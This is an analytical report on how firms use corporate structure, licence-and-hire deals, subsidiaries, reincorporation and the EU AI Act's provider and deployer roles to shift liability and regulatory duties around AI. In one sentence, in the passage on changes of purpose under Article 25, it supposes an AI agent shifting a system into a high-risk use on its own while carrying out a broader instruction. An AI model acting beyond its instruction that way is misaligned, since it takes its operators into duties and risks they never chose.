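Other remedies secure the money in advance. Katzman's *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* explains that US hazardous-waste laws require firms to guarantee that they can pay damages up to a set limit. With full insurance, the subsidiary in the example would pay a premium of at least $5 million a year without the safety system, but perhaps as little as $1 million with it. It would then buy the system, if the insurer could check that it worked.

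Small firms may struggle to get such cover. Gormley and Matsa report that policies for very large risks were often unavailable, and that many policies excluded claims made after the policy had ended. Insurers would find a new AI risk even harder to price because there is no record of past losses. If insurance is compulsory but nobody sells it, careful small firms have to leave the market along with careless ones.

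A minimum capital requirement avoids the need for an insurer but is expensive. The subsidiary would need another $240 million in capital to make the safety system worthwhile. If that capital cost 5 percentage points more a year than ordinary borrowing, as in the earlier example of bank conduits, the extra cost would be $12 million a year, while the safety system prevents only $4 million of expected harm. A parent guarantee is much cheaper for a rich group because it costs almost nothing unless there is an accident. An independent start-up has no parent and would have to pay a bank or insurer for an equivalent promise, so a law that requires guarantees favours large groups.

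### Who is liable for AI in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends liability without fault to software, including AI systems. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence. The directive covers products that firms market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update after that date probably brings a product under the new one.

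| Firm | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| AI provider or other software maker | Its product is defective, even if customers use it only through the cloud |
| Maker of a component, such as an AI model | The component made the finished product defective |
| Firm that puts its name or trademark on a product | On the same terms as the maker |
| Firm that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control | On the same terms as the maker, unless it proves that the harm came from a part it did not change |
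| Importer, or the maker's authorised representative in the EU | The maker is outside the EU, though the maker remains liable too |
| Supplier of open-source software outside any commercial activity | Not liable, but a firm that builds the software into a commercial product is |

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. A person rejected by a biased recruitment tool cannot claim under it for discrimination alone. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims, including claims against firms that use AI. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These other claims now depend mainly on national law.

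The product rules make several kinds of restructuring harder. When more than one firm is liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and a contract between the firms can't take that right away. A small software maker can agree with its customer that the customer won't try to recover damages from it, but linked companies count toward the software maker's size. The AI Act has a similar safeguard for simplified quality management.

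Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a firm that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer under the directive. They want the same test to decide who becomes a new provider under the AI Act, which has its own rule on substantial modification. If the modifier has no money, the victim will want to claim from the original developer. The developer can often defend itself by showing that the model was safe when released, but not if the modification was within its control, which includes changes by others that it authorised. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service has arguably authorised its customers' changes. It is less clear whether a developer authorises changes by releasing an open-weight model under a licence that lets anyone modify it.

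A parent can still place risky AI work in a thinly funded subsidiary, because the directive has no general rule making parents liable and requires neither insurance nor minimum capital. The subsidiary would have to develop the product and market it under its own name, because the parent could itself be liable as a manufacturer if it supplied a defective model, commissioned the product or lent its trademark. The structure is therefore least attractive to companies that rely on a famous brand. If every liable firm is insolvent, the directive lets governments compensate victims through a special scheme but does not require it.

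## How AI firms have structured around merger review and chip export controls

Parent companies use subsidiaries to protect their money from lawsuits. AI firms have also used company boundaries to take over a competitor's staff and technology without a merger filing, and to obtain American chips or capital that US rules keep from Chinese companies. These actions are mostly on the public record, but the firms give commercial reasons for them, and their actual motives usually have to be inferred.

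### How a licence-and-hire deal works

In the United States, a company that buys another's shares or assets for more than about $130 million must usually notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for mergers, and then wait at least 30 days. Hiring people requires no such filing. A non-exclusive licence generally doesn't either, because the seller can still use its technology and license it to others. A licence-and-hire deal combines the two:

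1. The buyer pays a start-up for a non-exclusive licence to its technology.
2. The start-up agrees not to sue the buyer for hiring its staff.
3. The buyer offers jobs to the founders and key engineers, who resign and sign new contracts.
4. The start-up may pass part of the licence fee on to its investors.
5. The start-up carries on under new managers, with its old name and whatever business the buyer didn't want.

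The buyer gets the people and the technology, which are most of what a young AI company has to sell. It also avoids a wait that can last many months if the authorities have doubts. In the introduction's inequality, that delay is probably the largest part of C, the cost that restructuring saves.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection AI, founded in 2022, built its own language models and a chatbot, Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the start-up's 70 employees. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) likened the deal to an "acqui-hire", the purchase of a company for its staff, except that Microsoft didn't purchase the company.

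Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* reports that Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $33 million for the promise not to sue. Both companies confirmed these main payments. An internal document shows that Inflection expected to spend $380 million buying back its investors' shares. If all of that came from Microsoft's $653 million, 58% of the money went to shareholders, much as a purchase price would. An insider put Microsoft's total cost above $1 billion, including pay for the employees it hired. Investors had previously valued Inflection at $4 billion.

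The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the other terms. Microsoft increased a line of credit it had given Inflection and obtained access to computing clusters. Because Inflection had lost so many engineers, Microsoft also agreed to have some of those it had hired provide technical support to Inflection for a transitional period.

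Inflection was still operating a year later. Its new chief executive, Sean White, said in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that Microsoft had only licensed Inflection's code and intellectual property, and that the company was still independent. It had bought two small companies and was selling models to businesses, including some that needed to keep their data on their own servers. It still ran Pi and trained new models, but White did not intend to compete to build systems with 500,000 or more specialised chips.

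Microsoft gave the CMA a commercial explanation for the structure of the Inflection deal. It said it already had a chatbot, Copilot, so it had no use for Pi, Pi's users or another trademark. It said it wanted the licence so that the people it hired could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. The CMA also heard that the deal gave the Inflection team money to keep working on consumer AI and let the remaining company concentrate on business customers.

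The CMA read internal documents from both companies and found the evidence broadly consistent with these explanations. It said some Microsoft documents indicated further motives, but the published decision omits them. The public record therefore doesn't establish that Microsoft chose the structure to avoid merger review.

After the deal, Inflection continued to deploy Pi, but most of the people who had developed it now worked on Copilot. If a law had made Inflection responsible for the safety of its models, Inflection would have kept that duty after losing most of the people able to carry it out.

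### Did it count as a merger?

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", as any employer does when it recruits staff and buys equipment. It said that each employee had decided individually whether to move, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that Inflection still owned its technology and could sell it to anyone.

The CMA looked at the substance of Microsoft's deal with Inflection. UK law defines an enterprise as the activities of a business, or part of them, so a buyer can acquire one without buying a company. The CMA asked whether Microsoft could continue something Inflection had been doing, and decided that it could because it had acquired a team with shared projects and know-how that was worth more than the same number of engineers recruited separately. The agreement not to sue also had to be in place before Microsoft made its job offers, which weakens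 the comparison with ordinary recruitment. In the CMA's view, hiring such a team may count as a merger even without a licence.

Germany's Bundeskartellamt and the European Commission agreed with the CMA that the deal was a merger. The Bundeskartellamt explained its position in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), and the news report *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* describes the Commission's position.

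| Authority | Its view of the deal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Microsoft took control of at least part of Inflection's business | Cleared on 4 September 2024 |
| European Commission | A "concentration" under EU merger rules | No decision, because all seven countries that had referred the case withdrew their requests |
| Bundeskartellamt | A de facto takeover | No power to review it, because Pi had too few German users |

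The structure did not mislead any of these authorities, but only one had the power to decide the case. The others were stopped by the thresholds that determine which mergers they may examine. The deal exceeded Germany's €400 million threshold for deal value, but Germany also requires the target to have substantial operations there. A young AI company can have a valuable team long before it has many customers in any one country.

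British law is more flexible. Inflection earned too little in the UK to meet the turnover test, so the CMA used an alternative test, which covers mergers that give the firms at least 25% of the supply of some service. It measured share by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, and counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft had a large investment in OpenAI. The combined share was 60% to 70%, of which Inflection contributed less than five percentage points. The CMA's discretion over how to measure share makes the test hard for companies to avoid, but also hard to predict.

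The CMA cleared the deal because Pi had few users and competitors didn't see it as much of a threat. Microsoft would therefore probably have received British approval for an ordinary takeover too, and the structure mainly saved it time. Any harm the CMA found would have been hard to remedy, because by September the former Inflection staff had worked at Microsoft for more than five months, and an authority can't easily send engineers back to their old employer.

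### Nvidia and Groq

A much larger deal has revived the question in the United States. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running trained models. It also hired several Groq executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price at $17 billion, though other reports put it at $20 billion.

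Soon afterwards, the Justice Department began investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and sent the company a formal request for information. The department has reached no conclusion and may find nothing wrong. Nvidia responded that the Groq story shows the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that this response defends the result without explaining why the deal took that form.

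The price is the best public evidence that Nvidia was buying more than a licence. Groq was last valued at about $7 billion, according to Xu's *规避反垄断审查？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Nvidia paid more than twice that for technology that Groq can still license to Nvidia's competitors. This suggests that Nvidia valued Groq's people highly, or that it valued speed, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia intended to avoid review.

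Intention matters more in this case than it did in Britain, where the CMA only had to show what Microsoft had acquired. Stanciuc expects the investigators to have difficulty, because antitrust law generally applies to changes of control and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. Section 801.90 of the federal merger-filing rules, a substance-over-form provision, does require the authorities to disregard any device that a company uses for the purpose of avoiding a filing. But they would have to prove that purpose, most likely from internal emails.

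The penalty is also small. In 2025 the maximum fine for failing to file was a little over $53,000 a day, or about $19 million for a full year, which is roughly 0.1% of $17 billion. Reuters reports that the Justice Department is unlikely to seek to undo the deal, so L in the inequality, the loss if an authority reclassifies the transaction, may be trivial for Nvidia. Even a high probability of losing the case would then do little to deter it.

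FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told Bloomberg in January 2026 that his agency had also begun examining whether companies design such deals to escape review, according to Xu. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal had asked both agencies to investigate several of them, including Nvidia's. Ferguson did not announce a new filing requirement, and companies have continued to use the structure. Wallstreetcn reported in August 2026 that Nvidia planned to pay $6 billion to license the models of Poolside, a start-up that makes AI for programmers, while investing another $1 billion and taking on more than 100 employees.

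Groq makes chips, so its deal moved hardware designers to another company and didn't directly change who builds AI models. Groq still runs its cloud service. The Poolside deal would move model developers, as Microsoft's did.

### Export controls and the subsidiaries of listed companies

US export controls raise a similar question about which companies count as a single company. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign companies it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send these companies controlled American goods, and BIS often refuses it.

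Traditionally, a listing on the US Entity List covered only the company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had named. A separately incorporated subsidiary could usually keep buying unless BIS listed it too. BIS listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023, but didn't add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. Inspur already had these subsidiaries, so it could benefit from the gap without restructuring. A company without any could set one up in weeks, faster than BIS could find and list it.

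The affiliates rule of September 2025 was meant to end this. It automatically extended the restrictions to any company that one or more listed companies own by at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Suppose one listed company owns 30% of a chip distributor and another owns 25%. Their combined 55% puts the distributor under the rule, even though neither controls it alone. If they sell six percentage points to a friendly investor, their combined stake drops to 49% and the automatic restriction no longer applies. Under the rule, exporters were also supposed to treat a smaller stake as a warning sign.

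Exporters reasonably objected that they would have to trace the owners of every foreign customer, sometimes through several countries with poor company records. But BIS suspended the rule for diplomatic reasons, about six weeks after it took effect. The one-year suspension began on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025), a Chinese report on the suspension, also links it to the trade talks.

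Just before the one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. Its notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treats the extension as part of the US-China trade truce. By January 2027, listed companies will have had more than 15 months to reduce their stakes below 50%. If the rule returned, it might therefore cover fewer companies than it would have in 2025.

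Buying chips through a subsidiary changes which company owns them, but the same corporate group can still build and deploy the same models. Some American AI safety laws also count affiliates together, though for a different purpose.

### Renting chips overseas

A Chinese AI company can also use American chips by renting computing power over the internet. Since October 2023, US rules have required a licence to sell the most advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in another country. But those rules covered the sale of chips, and a company that rents computing power doesn't take possession of the chips it uses.

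| How a Chinese company gets the computing | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| It imports advanced chips into China | Licence required | Licence required |
| Its Malaysian subsidiary buys the chips | Licence required, because the parent is in China | Licence required |
| It rents them from a foreign-owned data centre in Malaysia | Generally no licence | Licence required for the data centre's chips if it provides "significant" computing to such customers |

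The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training models in South-East Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese firms. Export controls probably explain part of this demand, because a company with plenty of chips at home would have less reason to train its models abroad. But AI companies everywhere rent computing power, and Alibaba and ByteDance both have many customers in the region.

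In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it covers data centres that provide significant computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

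BIS adopted one test based on corporate groups in the same month that it extended the suspension of another. The new test is harder to avoid through subsidiaries because it depends on where the ultimate parent is, not on whether BIS has listed a particular company. A customer could still try to stay below the "significant" level by renting from several data centres, so the test's effectiveness depends largely on how BIS adds up the rentals.

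Renting changes who owns and operates the hardware, but the Chinese company still builds the model and decides how to deploy it, so the risks from the model itself stay the same.

### Manus moves to Singapore

A rule based on where a parent company has its headquarters gives the company a reason to move them. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, had already moved its headquarters in 2025, although American investment rules are a more likely motive than chip controls.

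Manus makes an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched the product in March 2025. It became a Singapore company that summer and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Shortly before the move, it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm.

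The United States restricts American investment in some Chinese AI companies. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says that Manus's parent company bypassed those restrictions by reincorporating in Singapore. The move is well documented, but its purpose is an inference. Benchmark invested before the move, so its investment can't have legally depended on it, though reincorporating would have made later American funding or a sale easier. Manus also had ordinary reasons to leave China, since it wanted customers around the world and relied partly on models that Anthropic doesn't offer there.

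Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion, about four times its earlier $500 million valuation. Meta said it wanted one of the leading general-purpose agents and that the deal fully complied with the law. Chinese authorities began investigating almost immediately. In spring 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, cited national security and ordered the companies to undo the purchase.

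The order shows how far a government can disregard where a company is incorporated. Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. China Money Network interprets the decision as an attempt to stop American firms from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property, which the company had brought from China. Moving to Singapore may have eased American concerns about the company, but China still had an interest in it.

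Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it was independent again and told certain users that it would delete any data they had generated since the purchase, giving them until 23 August to make copies. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes Manus as saying it had to comply with rules "in specific parts of the world", but the quoted explanation doesn't identify the rules that required the deletion. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (China Daily, 2026), from Chinese state media, calls the reversal rare for a high-profile international technology deal.

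The move to Singapore changed Manus's legal home and part of its workforce, but the same founders kept building and running the agent. Meta's purchase mainly changed the owner. Manus kept its own brand and in February launched its agents on Telegram, a competitor of Meta's WhatsApp. The forced separation cost far more than the fine Nvidia might face, and users bore some of that cost.

By September 2026 the founders, Xiao Hong, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao, were back in control of Manus, which they call an "independent agent lab". China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that the company's future ownership was still unsettled, and that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, might become its biggest shareholder. A company that had left China and sold itself to an American buyer would then have a Chinese company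 as its largest shareholder.

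## The EU AI Act's line between providers and deployers of high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, a firm can change its legal role by putting its own name on another firm's system, retraining it or describing its purpose differently. This costs far less than the deals worth billions that Nvidia and Meta made to take over a team or a product. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, so these choices can determine which firm has to do the testing and paperwork, and sometimes whether any firm does.

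### From product safety to AI

EU product safety law mainly regulates manufacturers. A company that makes power tools checks them against the legal requirements before selling them, and the buyer follows the instructions. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act copied this arrangement, treating the provider as the manufacturer and the deployer (then called the "user") as the buyer. It also sorted AI by risk into unacceptable, high and limited, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. A system's category depended largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

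Legal scholars soon doubted that product rules would suit AI. In a 2021 article, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the draft back to product rules from the 1980s. Lilian Edwards argued in 2022 that AI isn't a finished product, because several organisations shape it and it keeps changing in use. General-purpose models made the difficulty obvious, because the developer of a large language model can't list everything that customers will do with it. If the developer named no high-risk purpose, a small company that built a recruitment tool on the model would have to vouch for software it had neither trained nor inspected.

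The largest AI companies lobbied for roughly that outcome. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems. The argument had merit, since a developer can't test its model for every bank and hospital, but it also served the companies' commercial interests.

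Lawmakers eventually left the high-risk duties with the provider of the system and wrote a separate chapter for models. According to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), fears that this late addition would harm European developers such as Mistral nearly kept the law from passing.

### How another firm becomes the provider

Article 25 of the Act sets out when a deployer, distributor or other firm takes over the provider's role. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways this can happen:

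- The firm puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider does this itself for most sensitive uses. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's assessed purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment.

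The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Since July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has specified that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

### A bank's credit-scoring system

Suppose a vendor develops software to score consumers who apply for loans, a use the Act lists as high-risk. A bank buys the software, puts its own name on it and later retrains it. The table shows the bank's role after each step, and the role it would have if it had kept the vendor's name on the software.

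| Step | Bank uses its own name | Bank keeps the vendor's name |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the system and uses it as instructed | Deployer | Deployer |
| Puts its own name on the system | Provider | Does not apply |
| Retrains it on recent loans, as the conformity assessment foresaw | Provider, no new assessment | Deployer |
| Adds data on customers' spending, which the assessment did not foresee and which affects accuracy for some groups | Provider, new assessment | Provider, new assessment |

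Renaming the software makes the bank the provider, even though every applicant gets the same score as before. The rule makes some sense, because people should be able to hold responsible the firm whose name they see. But if 50 banks sold the same software under their own names, assessing it 50 times would be wasteful. The Act therefore lets the vendor and the bank allocate the duties differently by contract. This option exists only for rebranding, so if the bank adds the spending data, no contract can keep it a deployer.

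The bank could also avoid the question by buying a system before the high-risk duties start in December 2027, since older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. The July 2026 amendments clarify that the date of the first sale decides this for every copy of the same type and model. If the vendor lawfully sold one copy in November 2027, it could keep selling identical copies for years without taking on the high-risk duties. On a literal reading, a bank could even rename its copy without losing the exemption, since a new name doesn't change the design. Retraining might end the exemption, so the bank would have a reason to avoid retraining an old system even when newer data would make it fairer.

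### When an update is a substantial modification

Routine updates are hard to distinguish from substantial modifications. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys a tool to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses the tool to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the vendor didn't anticipate these changes in its assessment, they are probably substantial, and the retailer becomes the provider.

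It is less clear whether smaller changes would make the retailer a provider. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, or retrain it every year on the latest applications. It might also use the vendor's settings menu to change how the tool weighs each skill and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which would change who gets interviews without changing any code or training data.

Whether a customer that adapts a system becomes its provider often depends on how much the vendor covered in its original assessment. Covering many kinds of use and retraining costs the vendor more at the start but leaves customers free to adapt the system, while covering one narrow use saves the vendor money and leaves any customer that wants more to pay for reassessment. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, and the vendor can make it without changing the software.

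Deployers can respond by limiting what they change. Yew and colleagues suggest that a deployer might adjust a model's behaviour through prompts instead of further training, and then argue that it hasn't modified the system. This defence looks weak because the Act defines a "substantial modification" by its effect on compliance or purpose, not by the technique used. Schnurr includes revised system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) among the changes that could matter. In practice, though, the defence may hold until someone measures the change's effect.

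A firm could also make a large change in small steps. If a bank retrains its system every quarter and each update lowers the approval rate for applicants under 25 by half a percentage point, the rate will be six points lower after three years, even though no single update looks important. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require periodic checks on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though he warns that the checks would cost firms money.

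Schnurr also wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, so that firms aren't afraid to improve their systems. He wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies and regulators. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the paper's series, and companies that update their software constantly would benefit from exempting routine updates. CERRE says the three companies bear no responsibility for the contents. The advice is still sound if it comes with the periodic checks, because a rule that makes every improvement expensive would keep outdated systems in use.

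The Commission promised guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain for 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). It was still preparing them when it published its draft on classification in May.

### Looking for weak points in advance

Yew and colleagues borrowed their method from computer security, where a "red team" attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. They searched the Act for opportunities for avoision, using precedents from other fields as a guide. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that fell outside the definition.

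The resulting taxonomy has three tiers, according to how much of the Act a firm escapes:

| Tier | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Avoid the Act altogether | An AI system outside the EU advises an employee there, who makes the formal decision about someone in the EU |
| Exemptions | Qualify for an exception | A company labels commercial work as research, or releases a model as open source with important parts missing |
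| Categories | Accept the Act but land in a lighter category | A company presents a product for schools as a general-purpose model |

In the scope tier, a firm might add a human reviewer or a layer of conventional software and argue that the result is no longer an AI system. Yew and colleagues point out that people tend to rely too much on a computer's advice, so a nominal reviewer may not reduce the risk. They recommend that lawmakers confirm such combinations remain covered, and that technical standards be written to narrow the exemptions. They also recommend independent risk assessments, because providers now do much of the classification and assessment themselves.

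The Commission's draft guidelines adopt part of the first recommendation. They treat several AI systems that feed one decision as a single system, and Slaughter and May quote them as saying that "split architectures are assessed as a whole" to prevent circumvention. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, notes that this extends to AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. A company therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a recruitment tool into separate programs that read CVs, score them and sort the scores. But the passage appears in a discussion of one exemption, and Slaughter and May think it is unclear whether the principle applies everywhere.

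Independent assessment would probably deter more avoision (conduct in the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion) than clearer definitions would, because a firm would have to justify its classification to an outside assessor. It would also raise costs for providers that classify their systems honestly, and the EU still has few organisations qualified to do the work.

### Narrow statements of intended use

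A provider can reduce its duties by describing its product narrowly. If the maker of a general-purpose assistant excludes recruitment from its intended purpose, the assistant may not count as high-risk. A customer that uses it to rank job applicants anyway changes that purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Yew and colleagues warn that this gives providers an incentive to be "unimaginative" about what customers might do.

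Such a statement also frees the original provider from the duty to help a new provider, if it clearly specifies that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. A customer that does so anyway may then have to document the accuracy and weaknesses of software it can't examine, without a right to help from the company that built it. But a separate rule requires suppliers of parts for high-risk systems, including AI models, to agree in writing on what information and access they will provide, and it has no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk uses. Schnurr finds it unclear which rule prevails when a firm builds a high-risk use on another firm's system after that firm has prohibited it. This matters more since July 2026, when the amendments made breaches of either rule punishable by the same fines as most other provider duties.

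Under the Commission's draft, banning high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough to avoid high-risk status if the provider's advertising or examples promote those uses. A system also counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything, without consistent limits. DLA Piper (2026) interprets this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems that providers may find hard to rebut. If the Commission keeps this wording, a company that sold a system for schools as "general-purpose" could make its position worse. The draft doesn't settle whether a company could avoid the high-risk rules by supplying only a model, because a model without a product around it isn't an AI system.

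Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) advises providers to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they intend to sell a high-risk system. This is ordinary legal advice, and a provider that hasn't tested its product for recruitment should tell customers not to use it for that. Excluding a use becomes arbitrage if the provider knows that many customers ignore the exclusion and continues to profit from those customers. The guidelines are not binding and were still a draft in September 2026.

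A system's purpose can change without anyone deciding to change it. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. The personnel department first uses it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates' skills and degrees. At some point the company may have become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing. An AI agent could make the same shift by itself while carrying out a broader instruction. Article 25 is written for changes of purpose made by a person or firm, so it fits this case badly. A low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn thousands of ordinary employers into providers, while a high one would leave some decisions about people's jobs outside the high-risk rules.

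### Evidence from companies since 2025

Since Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision, a few companies have described how they chose their roles. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (2025), Endal, Vcric and colleagues, a group of compliance professionals, write that businesses "typically seek to avoid" taking on a provider's duties as a result of modifying AI, and they give two examples.

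Unique AI, a Swiss company, sells a platform on which banks, insurers and private equity firms build AI agents for tasks such as investment research and customer checks. It obtained a legal opinion and concluded that it is a distributor, not a provider, when it hosts the software for a client. It argues that it uses existing products from Microsoft and OpenAI and adds prompts, document search and database queries without altering the underlying language model. It also excludes high-risk uses.

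That conclusion is open to doubt. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the Act's definition of a distributor, which covers only firms that are not themselves the provider. A company that combines another firm's model with its own tools and sells the result under its own name seems to have developed a system, even if it didn't change the model. Whether the company counts as a provider or a distributor may matter little as long as clients respect the exclusion, because systems outside the high-risk category carry few duties, but it would matter a great deal if a bank used the platform to decide who gets a loan.

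The other example is an unnamed IT company that sells chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It accepted that it was the provider of a system, but stayed out of the high-risk category by banning high-risk uses in its policy and restricting them technically. The technical limits make this more convincing than a contract clause alone. At least one vendor has instead accepted the heavier role of provider, and is named as such in the June 2026 contract terms in Unless' *EU AI Act compliance*.

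These cases show that companies take legal advice on their roles and sometimes design products around it, but not that any company reorganised just to avoid a duty. Unique AI assessed its own conformity in 2024, long before it had to, which isn't typical of a firm trying to escape the rules. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so there are no enforcement cases.

### Which authority supervises the system

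The division of work can also determine who supervises a system. The original Article 75 gave the AI Office powers over a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its general-purpose model. A company could have put those powers in doubt by having a subsidiary build the system. The July 2026 amendments removed that doubt by also covering systems and models developed by different companies in the same undertaking.

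Suppose an AI company wants to offer a recruitment tool based on its own model. If the company or its subsidiary develops the tool, the AI Office supervises it. If the company licenses the model to an unrelated firm, which builds the tool and sells it under its own name, national authorities normally supervise it. The model, the applicants and even most of the profit could be the same in both cases. A partner in which the AI company held only a small stake would probably count as unrelated, because whether two companies form a single undertaking generally depends on control.

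National authorities remain responsible for some systems even when one group makes everything:

- AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices
- AI for critical infrastructure
- AI that law enforcement, border authorities or financial institutions provide, where special national supervisors are responsible
- AI for the administration of justice

The AI Office supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, regardless of who develops it. The Office's exclusive authority covers a system's deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider.

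Under these rules, the bank's choice of name also affects who supervises the system. Suppose the vendor of the credit-scoring system belongs to the group that trained the underlying model. The AI Office supervises the vendor, while a national authority supervises the bank as deployer. If the bank puts its own name on the system, it becomes the provider, and a national financial supervisor becomes responsible for the system as well.

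A company is unlikely to hand a valuable product to an outsider just to change which authority supervises it. The company would lose control and some of the profit, and the AI Office would still supervise the model. A company might do so if it already wanted a partner and expected the national authority to be slower or more lenient, as some technology companies have sought Irish oversight of their data processing. A national authority that suspects a breach by a system under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

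### What happens to information after an accident

A serious incident under the Act can be an injury or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. How an incident is reported depends on who built the system. The table covers high-risk systems outside the exceptions above.

| Who provides the system | Where the provider reports | What the model's developer learns |
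|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | AI Office, which informs a national authority | It has the information already |
| Its subsidiary | AI Office, which informs a national authority | Whatever the group shares internally |
| An unrelated firm | National authority | Mainly what the contract provides for |
| A customer that modified the system | National authority | Possibly nothing, even about the modification |

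Deployers must report serious incidents to both the provider and the authorities. The reporting rules are weaker between the provider of the system and the developer of the model. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), another CERRE paper, finds that the Act doesn't require them to tell each other about serious incidents unless the model is classed as having systemic risk. Developers of other models have no comparable duty to monitor what happens after release.

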